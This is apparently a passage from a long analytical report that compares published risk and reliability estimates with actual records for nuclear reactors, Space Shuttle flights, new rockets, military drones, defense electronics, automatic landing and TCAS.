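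The same failure had happened three days earlier. The operators had shut the reactor down by hand that time too, and the staff didn't notice that the breakers had failed to respond to the automatic signal. They restarted the plant, and the NRC later fined its owners $850,000 for doing so, the agency's largest fine until then (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fission Stories #106*). The staff didn't find the earlier failure until they re-examined a computer printout on February 26, the NRC reported. Without the second failure, the first might have stayed in the incident record as a normal shutdown.

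*Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* reports that Salem was the first US commercial plant to fail to shut down automatically on a valid signal. The shutdown failed twice. The reactor was at low power both times, and nothing was damaged.

The Salem failures suggest that EPRI's estimate was much too low. A rate of 0.3 failures per 100,000 demands means one failure in about 330,000 demands. NRC staff expected five to eight events requiring a shutdown per reactor-year, so even at eight a year, the average wait for a failure would be more than 40,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors had run for only about 15,000 reactor-years in total by the end of 2012. The staff's own range, between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, fits better, because at the pessimistic end a failure would occur every 1,250 to 2,000 reactor-years. The two Salem failures had the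 same cause and should probably count as one event, so they can't narrow the estimate further.

Plants had already reported that one breaker of a pair had stuck. In data up to 1982, a breaker failed about four times per 1,000 demands. If the two breakers failed independently, both would fail together 16 times per million demands, but the NRC's 1983 estimate was 200 per million. According to the minutes of an NRC advisory meeting, an NRC task force blamed the breaker failures at Salem on poor maintenance and management. Both problems affect every breaker in a plant.

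After Salem, Westinghouse plants changed the breakers so that the automatic signal triggered both release mechanisms. The NRC expected this to cut joint failures to 50 in a million. Eide and colleagues used later data to estimate a rate of 1.6 in a million, about thirty times lower, but the data included only one partial or complete joint failure.

#### The record after Salem

Eide and colleagues examined the years 1984 to 1995. They started after Salem because they wanted to measure the modified system. That is sensible for judging later plants, but it leaves out the worst known failure.

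Westinghouse plants had 1,845 unplanned shutdowns in those years, and the system worked every time. At the NRC's request, plant owners had by then produced their own risk assessments, in which estimates for this system ranged from 0.12 to 18 failures per 100,000 demands. There were too few shutdowns to show which of these estimates were accurate. Even at the highest estimate, the expected number of failures in 1,845 demands is 0.33, and the chance of seeing none is 72%.

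Eide and colleagues therefore estimated the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. They reviewed about 15,000 reports, found 800 to 900 relevant component failures, and put the resulting rates into a fault tree. They estimated 2.2 system failures per 100,000 demands, with a 90% range of 0.6 to 5.7, or about 0.55 if the calculation includes operators pressing the manual switch. The 2.2 figure is near the middle of the plants' own figures and close to the 3 per 100,000 that the NRC had recommended in 1978. EPRI's estimate was about seven times lower, even though EPRI had assessed an earlier, less reliable version of the system.

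The agreement is reassuring about the components, but 2.2 is a calculated figure, and a fault tree with real failure rates can still omit a cause. Common-cause failures make up about 95% of the figure, and nearly half comes from the possible joint failure of two circuit cards, one in each set of electronics. The analysts counted no such joint failures. They left out a 1989 case in which maintenance workers had disabled both cards at one plant, because the reactor was shut down and the staff found the fault before restarting it. In 1991, maintenance workers disabled a single card at another plant. Nobody noticed until the reactor was running and needed to shut down, but the other card worked.

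Most plants' estimates had treated the breakers as the main weakness, but breakers contributed less than 10% of the total. A plant's estimate could therefore have been roughly right about the total but wrong about the main source of failure.

*General Electric Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999) calculated that automatic shutdown systems in General Electric's boiling-water reactors would fail 0.58 times per 100,000 demands. The plants' own estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 100 failures per 100,000 demands, and many were well above the calculated figure. The plants therefore overestimated failures more often than they underestimated them, though common-cause failures account for over 99% of the calculated figure and are the hardest part to estimate.

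### Core damage across the whole plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. It estimated that core damage would occur once per 20,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400 described it as significant that similar reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. But even if such accidents occurred once per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been 82%.

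NRC staff soon found that turbine-driven pumps failed 10 to 100 times as often as the study had assumed. In their preliminary view, the newer failure data might roughly triple the study's core-melt figure. After a critical review of the study, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the overall risk figures reliable.

In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The world's commercial reactors had run for about 2,000 reactor-years by 1980, and the study's rate implied about 0.1 core melts over that period. One accident was unlikely if the estimate was right, but not unlikely enough to reject it.

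#### Counting near misses

To get more data, the NRC commissioned a study of precursors, published in 1982. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), the study's analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, picked out 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. For each precursor, analysts estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage, given what had already failed. They add up these chances, so ten precursors with a 1% chance each make a tenth of an accident, and divide the total by the reactor-years to get an accident frequency.

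*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the NRC put the accident rate for 1969–79 at about one per 435 reactor-years. That is 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate. The NRC's figure counts Three Mile Island as a whole accident. Wheatley and colleagues consider this an overcount because a stuck valve could have closed in time and prevented the damage.

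The nuclear industry rescored the 52 events and got much lower risks. For the ten most serious, its figures averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. That average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the risk at 100%. For the other nine, the industry's figures averaged only about 2% of the NRC's. It put the risk from a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama at less than a hundredth of the NRC's figure.

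Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, goes too far in concluding that such calculations prove nothing, but the gaps are wide enough that a precursor total depends partly on who did the scoring. The industry's reply also still counted the one real accident, and even one accident in the first decade or so of large-scale operation was more than the 1975 figure would have led us to expect.

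#### What forty years of accidents can rule out

The later record is longer, but the comparison depends on what counts as an accident. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation up to the end of 2012. Three were at Fukushima in 2011. The others were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany, and Saint-Laurent in France, where a small amount of fuel melted in one reactor in 1969 and in another in 1980. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) includes only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and counts Fukushima both as one event and as three.

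The table compares several of these choices with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years. The number of US reactor-years comes from Wheatley and colleagues.

| Accidents included | Reactor-years | Expected | Seen | Error factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight damaged cores | 15,247 | 0.76 | 8 | 10 | 4.5 to 21 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one event | 15,247 | 0.76 | 6 | 7.9 | 2.9 to 17 |
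| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one event each | 15,247 | 0.76 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.8 to 12 |
| US reactors only | 4,300 | 0.22 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.1 to 26 |

By most of these counts, the estimate was too low for reactors worldwide, probably by a factor of three to twenty. But the study was about US reactors, and their record is still consistent with the estimate.

Raju tested much lower figures, which manufacturers had published for new designs. Areva, for example, predicted core damage in its EPR reactor about once per 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju began by treating every possible accident rate as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to update on the record. After $n$ accidents in $T$ reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed rate $\lambda_0$ is

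$$P(\lambda \le \lambda_0) = \int_0^{\lambda_0} \frac{T(\lambda T)^n e^{-\lambda T}}{n!}\, d\lambda$$

The probability is about $5 \times 10^{-24}$ using eight accidents and Areva's figure, or $3 \times 10^{-18}$ if Fukushima counts as one event. Raju concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's figures with near certainty.

The arithmetic is right, but it tests whether earlier reactors had an accident rate as low as the one Areva gave for a new reactor, the EPR. No EPR had entered service by the end of 2012, so none of the accidents or reactor-years in the calculation came from one.

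Raju anticipated this objection and repeated the test with an accident rate that fell as the industry gained experience. The probability for the EPR was still only $3 \times 10^{-16}$, or $10^{-11}$ with Fukushima counted as one event. But Raju assumed in advance that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the earliest reactors. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the historical average, so a model with that limit was almost certain to reject it.

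A limit of 50 may well be realistic, and nothing in the record supports a 740-fold improvement. But the case against Areva's figure then depends on a judgment about how quickly reactors can get safer, and it is far less certain than the tiny probabilities make it look.

Pooling different reactors raises a similar problem. Chernobyl and the Saint-Laurent reactors used graphite to slow neutrons, unlike the water-cooled designs that Areva and Westinghouse were selling. Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling Western reactors of the same generation because a few vendors built most of them and they face similar dangers. Raju still got a negligible probability when he assumed that French reactors were twice as safe as the world average, but a factor of two barely matters when the gap is a factor of 740.

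Raju counts the three Fukushima accidents separately because each reactor contributes its own years of operation. This gives the right average rate, but the accidents weren't independent, because one tsunami caused all three. The tsunami also disabled twelve of the site's thirteen backup generators. Raju points out that if each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing twelve would be about one in 100 billion. The shared cause undermines the plant's risk assessment, but it also weakens the statistical evidence against that assessment, so it is safer to count Fukushima as one accident, for a total of six.

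The best-supported objection is that safety improves over time. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) sets out the argument that operators fix weaknesses after each accident, so the accident rate isn't constant. Wheatley and colleagues looked for this effect in US precursor events and found that the estimated accident frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. Their average for US plants since 1980 is about one core-damage accident per 17,000 reactor-years. This is close to the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which seems to have been fairly accurate for later, improved plants, though a poor estimate for those of its own time.

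Precursor analysis has two limitations. Precursor scores come from PRA models, and the NRC's models did not include about 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Precursors also give little warning of a rare external disaster. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimate 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years without the 2011 tsunami events and 13.5 with them. An analyst using this method in 2010 would presumably have found nothing unusual about the region.

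Raju also argues that reactor suppliers don't believe their own figures. India's law let plant operators recover some compensation from suppliers of faulty equipment, and foreign suppliers refused to accept this. Yet if one reactor model on offer had a core-damage rate of one in 10 million per year, insurance against the maximum legal liability should have cost about 2,500 rupees a year. This is some evidence for his claim, but a company might also refuse because a future government could lift the liability cap, or because insurers charge far more than the expected loss for a huge and uncertain risk.

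### Testing a plant against its own later record

*Comparing PRAs with Operating Experience* (Picard and Martz, 1998) avoids the problem of pooling by comparing each plant's PRA with failures at that plant. This is possible only for systems that fail fairly often. The paper's example is high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a boiling-water reactor if the reactor starts to lose coolant.

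A PRA gives a range of possible failure probabilities for such a system, some more likely than others. Picard and Martz draw one probability from that range and simulate as many demands as the plant later had. They repeat this many times to get the distribution of failure counts that the PRA predicts. Then they check how many simulated counts are at least as extreme as the real one. If very few are, there is probably an error in either the PRA or the plant's data.

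Picard and Martz tested the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of eleven plants and concluded that they were consistent with the record. At Unit 1 of the Hatch plant in Georgia, the PRA implied about two failures in 26 demands, but six occurred. Only 2% of the simulated counts were that high. Across eleven plants, however, chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme, in either direction, about a third of the time.

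A result of "consistent" is only weak evidence that a plant's estimate was accurate. With 16 to 42 demands per plant, an estimate has to be badly wrong to fail the test, and a PRA with a wide enough range will pass almost any test. Picard and Martz's figures add up to about 32 expected failures across the eleven plants and 41 observed, and nine of the eleven had more failures than expected. The overall excess of about 30% is small by the standards of risk assessment. However, the counts are approximate because Picard and Martz had to reconstruct them from published failure probabilities.

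The choice of these eleven plants may also make the method look more accurate than it is. An earlier comparison, which Picard and Martz cite, covered 23 plants between 1987 and 1993. The observed failure probability was within a factor of two of the PRA's estimate at twelve plants and at least three times higher at ten. The remaining plant's PRA lacked the detail needed for a comparison. By Picard and Martz's figures, only one of their eleven plants was off by a factor of three or more, so they seem to have tested mostly plants whose estimates already matched the record. The earlier comparison ignored uncertainty in the data, so chance could explain some of the ten large gaps. But if chance explained them all, some plants should also have had failure probabilities at least three times lower than their PRAs estimated, and none did.

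## How did estimates for rockets, spacecraft and military drones compare with their losses?

Analysts have far fewer events to count for spacecraft than for reactor pumps. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger and its crew during launch in January 1986, and Columbia and its crew during reentry in February 2003. The Shuttle risk estimates differed so widely that even two losses are enough to rule some of them out.

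### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* for the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

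Outside consultants had disagreed almost as much before the accident. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list a 1982 estimate by the J. H. Wiggins company of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgment. A year later, R. K. Weatherwax took a similar approach but relied more on failure data, and got about 1 in 35.

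| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Error factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 1,480 | 180 to 5,350 |
| Wiggins, optimistic end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0135 | 148 | 18 to 535 |
| Wiggins, pessimistic end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 15 | 1.8 to 54 |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 5.4 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 to 1.9 |

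If management's estimate were right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about one in a million. Even the highest estimate in the Wiggins range was very probably too low. The record is consistent with both the engineers' figure and Weatherwax's, and doesn't show which was more accurate.

Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after Challenger, when they already knew of one loss in 25 flights, so they have a small advantage in this table. The 110 later flights are a fairer test. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, NASA would have expected to lose about 1.1 shuttles in those flights, and it lost one.

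#### How management could believe 1 in 100,000

Earlier flights gave plenty of evidence against such a low figure. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought better parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two solid rockets, so its risk from them would be double.

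NASA officials rejected this comparison because the earlier rockets carried no people. They wrote in 1985 that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be, in which case they had used a design target as a prediction.

Managers also treated past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets, and nobody fully understood why this happened on some flights and not others. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through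 under the expected load, the design has failed, and the intact two thirds of the beam are not a safety margin.

The officials did have a formula for predicting erosion, but they got it by fitting a curve to data in which the actual depth ranged from half to twice the prediction. In any case, 24 flights without a loss are weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they rule out only a risk of loss above about 1 in 8 per flight.

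The estimates for the Shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines were just as far apart. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100. Management again claimed 1 in 100,000, the same as its figure for the whole Shuttle, which implied that nothing else on the Shuttle could fail.

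The flight record doesn't show which engine estimate was most accurate, because no engine ever destroyed a Shuttle. At Marshall's rate, the chance of no such loss in 135 flights was about 64%, and even at the independent engineer's rate it was between 7% and 26%. NASA's later risk model put the chance of a catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652 per mission. That is much closer to Marshall's figure than to the manufacturer's or management's, but it is also an estimate.

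#### The later risk assessments

NASA produced its first in-house probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the Shuttle in 1995. It covered the propulsion and three systems of the orbiter (the part that carried the crew), and it put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 131 per flight. An unpublished 1998 analysis put it at 1 in 234. The 1995 figure implied about 0.5 losses over the rest of the program, and the 1998 figure about 0.2. The one later loss, Columbia, is compatible with both estimates but fits the 1998 one less well.

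The full assessments came after Columbia and put the risk between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated 1 in 85 in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* and noted that this agreed well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears, because the analysts already knew about both accidents. They also modeled the Shuttle as it was in 2009, after years of repairs, while the loss record averages over every earlier version. NASA lost no Shuttles in the 22 flights after Columbia, which are the flights that could test the estimate. At a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, the chance of that result was 77%.

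In the 2009 model, the largest risk had become tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, at 1 in 277 per mission, or 31% of the total. The estimated risk from debris striking the orbiter during launch, the cause of Columbia's loss, had fallen from 1 in 250 in the previous version of the model to 1 in 840. About half of that improvement came from reducing foam loss, and the rest from inspecting and repairing the orbiter in space or rescuing its crew.

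#### Recalculating the early flights

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated in hindsight how dangerous the Shuttle's earlier flights had been. It took the then-current PRA, which included everything NASA had learned in 30 years, and changed it to match the Shuttle's design at important points in its history, starting with the first flight. The estimated risk was much higher than anyone had predicted.

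The recalculated chance of losing the crew on the first Shuttle flight was about 1 in 12. A news report carried by collectSPACE gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. At about 1 in 10, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in those 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none was roughly 29%, so the record is consistent with the model, though NASA was a little lucky if the model is right.

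Benjamin and colleagues then tried to separate the risks an analyst could have known about from those that only the accidents revealed. In Hamlin's list of accident scenarios, they replaced the probabilities of solid rocket failure and of debris strikes during launch with the much lower values NASA assigned after fixing both problems. The result approximates the estimate of a careful analyst who had listed both dangers but badly underrated them. This change lowers the total risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. By the 25th flight, the risk from all causes was about five times the risk from known causes alone.

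If the true risk before Challenger was about 1 in 10, management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 10,000. Causes that nobody had properly appreciated account for a factor of five. The remaining factor of 2,000 is the gap between management's estimate and the roughly 1 in 50 that a competent PRA could have found from what people already knew.

Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, people at NASA knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks "underappreciated" rather than unknown. They blame overconfidence after earlier successes, as well as poor checking of models. For example, nobody had adequately tested the model of foam damage to the wing's front edge across the full range of flight conditions.

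The gap between total and known risk narrowed in jumps. Hamlin found that risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody was working on the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. By the 87th flight, total risk was about three times the risk from known causes. Total risk then rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more foam came off and hit the orbiter. At about the same time, the 1998 analysis gave the most optimistic of NASA's PRA figures. Repairs after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%, and by the end of the program it had fallen almost tenfold from its early level.

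Some hidden risk may still have remained by then. Benjamin and colleagues' two curves differ only in the two causes that destroyed Shuttles, and the known-risk curve uses modern values for those causes throughout, so the curves have to meet at the end. Neither curve would include a serious fault that happened never to cause an accident.

### New rockets

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough that their launch records show the same early danger without a risk model. Benjamin and colleagues summarize launches from 1957 to 1999 for nineteen rocket families, including the Shuttle, and count a launch as a failure if it didn't reach orbit. Five of the nineteen first launches failed. For the fifteen families that had flown at least five times, subtracting one column of the table from another gives their later record.

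| Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First launch, 19 families | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Second to fifth launches, 15 families | 17 of 60 | 28% |
| Sixth launch onward, the same 15 families | about 228 of 3,584 | 6% |

The second to fifth launches were no safer than the first. Eleven of the fifteen rocket families succeeded on their first launch, but nine of those eleven had a failure within the next four launches. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that a rocket is reliable once it has reached orbit.

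An analyst who assumed that new rockets would be as reliable as mature ones would have underestimated their failures by a factor of 4.4 (95% interval 2.7 to 6.7). At the mature failure rate of about 6%, the first 75 launches would have had about five failures, but they had 21. The true gap is probably larger, because the data group all versions of a rocket together. For example, the first Ariane 5 failed in 1996, but it counts as a late launch of a family that began in 1979. The records don't include the reliability that each manufacturer claimed, so we can't calculate how far off those claims were.

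A rocket's early reliability depended a lot on whether its design was new or adapted from an earlier rocket. US developers built Atlas from scratch in a hurry, and it had ten failures in its first 19 flights. Delta's designers started from Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that Atlas's initial risk was about three times the risk from its known causes, while Delta's was about equal to it. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, the ratio was about ten.

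Those ratios are less certain than the Shuttle's. Hardly any of these programs had a PRA, so the "known" share is inferred from the pattern of failures rather than taken from an earlier estimate. Other researchers have calculated quite different initial failure rates from the same launches.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each rocket's record and found that the chance of loss typically halved in about 40 flights. They draw the same curve for the Shuttle, but it conflicts with Hamlin's finding that Shuttle risk changed in steps and barely fell before Challenger. Steps are a better description of any single vehicle, because engineers fix a fault once it appears, and successful flights before then don't remove it. The smooth curve is probably best read as an average over many such repairs, so a new rocket may not be twice as safe by its fortieth flight.

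### Military drones

Drones carry no crew, and the US military accepted higher crash rates for them than it would have for crewed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2003) put the drone accident rate at 100 times that of crewed aircraft. The Defense Department's reliability study of the same year, quoted in Government of Canada (2008), concluded that drones needed to improve by "one or two orders of magnitude" to match crewed aircraft.

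Pentagon figures from 2002 count Class A mishaps, the most serious category, which covers the loss of an aircraft or severe damage to it.

| Aircraft | Early version, mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 363 | 139 |
| Hunter | 255 (before 1996) | 16 (since 1996) |
| Predator | 43 | 31 |
| F-16 fighter, for comparison | | 3.5 |

The Pioneer had 363 serious accidents per 100,000 hours, or about one every 275 hours. The Pentagon pointed out that comparing it with a fighter isn't entirely fair, because commanders send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a pilot.

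The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* set a goal for larger drones of fewer than 20 mishaps per 100,000 hours by fiscal year 2009, and fewer than 15 by 2015. These were modest targets rather than predictions. Later Hunters had already met the 2009 target, and later Predators needed to cut their mishap rate by only about a third to meet it.

The Air Force beat the targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks had 13 Class A mishaps in fiscal 2011, or 3.8 per 100,000 hours. Those figures imply about 340,000 flight hours, in which the 2015 target would have allowed 51 mishaps. The 2011 rate was a quarter of the target, four years before the deadline, and the interval for that ratio, 0.13 to 0.43, is well below 1.

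That average largely reflects the Predator, which flew about 239,000 hours that year, three times as many as in 2007 and around 70% of the total. By then the Predator had been in action for more than a decade. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2010) gives its larger successor, the Reaper, a loss rate of 16.4 per 100,000 hours in 2009, its third year of service. The Predator's rate was down to 8.2, about the level of single-engine private planes. The Reaper's designers had learned from the Predator, and its early loss rate was far lower than the Predator's had been, but it still crashed about twice as often as the Predator did in 2009. The fleet's average would probably have underestimated the losses of a new drone.

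The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* argues that fighters and long-range reconnaissance aircraft had mishap rates similar to or higher than the drones' at the same stage of development. Yet it quotes early rates of 3.68 for the F-16 and 1.26 for the F-15. The drones' 2011 average roughly matches the F-16's rate, but the Reaper's rate in its third year was more than four times as high.

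A reliability figure for the aircraft alone would also have missed many of the accidents. The Defense Department's 2003 study attributed 17% of drone mishaps to human error, Adams (2005) reports, while other studies put the share between 34% and 51%. An Air Force study then re-examined 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 using a standard scheme for classifying human factors and found them in 133, or 60%. Part of the difference must come from definitions, since a human factor can be present in an accident without being its main cause. But if the highest figure is right, a large share of these accidents would have happened even with perfect hardware.

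### Electronics and the Pentagon's handbook

Until the 1990s, US defense contractors often had to predict the reliability of their electronics with a manual called MIL-HDBK-217. It gives each type of component a base failure rate, which the engineer multiplies by factors for conditions such as temperature and quality. For one common kind of transistor, the formula is

$$\lambda_p = \lambda_b\,\pi_T\,\pi_R\,\pi_S\,\pi_Q\,\pi_E$$

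where $\lambda_b$ is the base rate and the other terms adjust for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Suppose a part has a base rate of 0.01 failures per million hours, its temperature doubles this and its environment multiplies it by five. The predicted rate is 0.1 per million hours. A device with a thousand such parts would fail 100 times per million hours, so its mean time between failures (MTBF) would be 10,000 hours.

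*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to a National Research Council report on defense reliability, collects comparisons between such predictions and results from tests or use. In one, Army analysts surveyed US defense systems ranging from radios to missile launchers. Every prediction in the survey was too optimistic, with the predicted mean time between failures 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated one.

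By contrast, predictions for commercial electronics and aircraft parts were mostly too pessimistic. Of fourteen products, twelve ran at least twice as long between failures as the handbook or a similar method predicted, and the best ran 12.2 times as long. The other two ran only 54% and 64% as long as predicted. Peter and colleagues describe the gap for office computers as three orders of magnitude, but by their own figures the computers ran 7.5 and 11.8 times as long between failures as predicted.

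Predictions also erred in both directions within a single competition. In 1987 the Army tested radios from nine vendors, each with a handbook prediction of mean time between failures (MTBF). The error factor for the failure rate is the predicted MTBF divided by the observed one.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
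| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Six of the nine predictions were too optimistic and three too pessimistic. The predictions varied by less than a factor of four, while the radios' actual reliability varied by a factor of 135. D's and E's radios had the same predicted reliability, but E's failed twelve times as often.

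Among these nine vendors, radios with higher predictions did tend to last longer, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, so Peter and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the handbook couldn't even rank the vendors. But with so few vendors, the correlation could easily be chance, and the best radio lasted almost twice as long as the one with the highest prediction.

The handbook could predict too many failures or too few. Its data were often out of date, which made newer and better parts look unreliable. When engineers extended one of its formulas from 4K memory chips to 64K chips, the predicted mean time between failures was 13 seconds. But the handbook also counted only failures of parts. Two surveys cited by Peter and colleagues found that parts caused 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems, with the rest coming from design, manufacturing, software and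 other causes. At those rates, even a perfect prediction for every part would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about five or six.

Neither flaw explains why every prediction in the defense survey was too optimistic, or why one was off by a factor of 218. Incentives may be part of the reason. Contractors had to meet reliability requirements, and according to one critique that Peter and colleagues quote, engineers often worked backward from the reliability goal to the failure rates. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) found that perceived urgency often led the military to field systems that hadn't demonstrated adequate reliability.

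By 1990 even a defender of the handbook conceded that it was "not intended to predict field reliability". The Army later barred it from requests for bids because its predictions could mislead. Yet in a 2008 survey by a Navy research center, 80% of respondents said they still used it.

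## Which predictions for cockpit and car safety systems held up?

Safety devices for aircraft and cars are a more balanced sample than the systems discussed so far, most of which became well known because they failed. The car devices are easier to check because millions of drivers use them. The prediction for a safety device is often a benefit, such as the share of crashes it will prevent. Unlike with the error factor, a ratio of measured to predicted benefit below 1 means the prediction was too optimistic.

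### Automatic landing

In the 1960s, Britain's Air Registration Board required that automatic landing systems cause fewer than one fatal accident per ten million landings. This was a requirement, not a forecast. It was not yet in the published airworthiness code, and Mayes noted in *Autolanding and Safety* (put online in 2010) that the rules for blind landing were still in technical notes and working drafts.

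The British government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit developed a landing system that followed a radio beam towards the runway and used a radio altimeter for the final descent. In December 1962 the aviation minister told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only accident rates above about one in 3,300 landings. Demonstrating a rate of one in ten million with the same confidence would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident.

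Trials could show how accurately the system landed, because every landing provided data. Evidence that the equipment would almost never fail had to come mainly from analysis. Suppose a landing computer fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is dangerous only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown. The chance of a failure in that time is one in 120,000, which is far too high. If a second, independent computer can take over, the chance that both fail is about one in 14 billion. If 1% of failures have a common cause that disables both computers, the chance rises to about one in 12 million, which barely meets the requirement.

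The developers introduced automatic landing in stages. On the VC10 airliner, the system was to control only the aircraft's pitch at first, while the pilot kept it lined up with the runway. Ministers expected passenger flights to use automatic landing in adequate visibility from 1967 and to begin blind landings by 1969 (Hansard (1964)). In November 1965 some British European Airways Tridents carried part of the equipment, but their crews could use it only within visibility limits (Hansard (1965)). In clear weather a pilot can see the runway and take over, so the airline can learn about failures without an accident.

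Automatic landing systems may well have met the one-in-ten-million requirement, but the service record is too small to confirm it, even if it includes no fatal accidents. An airline fleet that made 100,000 automatic landings a year would need 300 years to reach the 30 million needed to support that figure. General airline accident rates don't help, because they don't show how many landings were automatic or how many of those ended in a fatal accident.

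### TCAS II and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate to give opposite instructions. The FAA has required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since the end of 1993 (Drumm, 1996).

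Analysts predict the benefit of TCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, with a risk ratio, which is the chance of a near collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean TCAS prevents 90% of near collisions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested one version by generating 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic and running them with different combinations of equipment and pilot responses. The risk ratio depends on the equipment and on how pilots respond, so no single ratio describes TCAS.

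A prediction's accuracy also depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are. Before TCAS II won international approval, researchers simulated its behavior in real encounters recorded by radar. The results seemed to conflict with the original safety studies, because real aircraft met in ways the studies had not assumed. The developers changed the logic, but even then the favorable results were averages and assumed that pilots followed the instructions promptly.

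On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew instead followed an air traffic controller, who had told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. TCAS didn't reverse its instructions once the Tupolev was going the wrong way, although a reversal might have prevented the collision.

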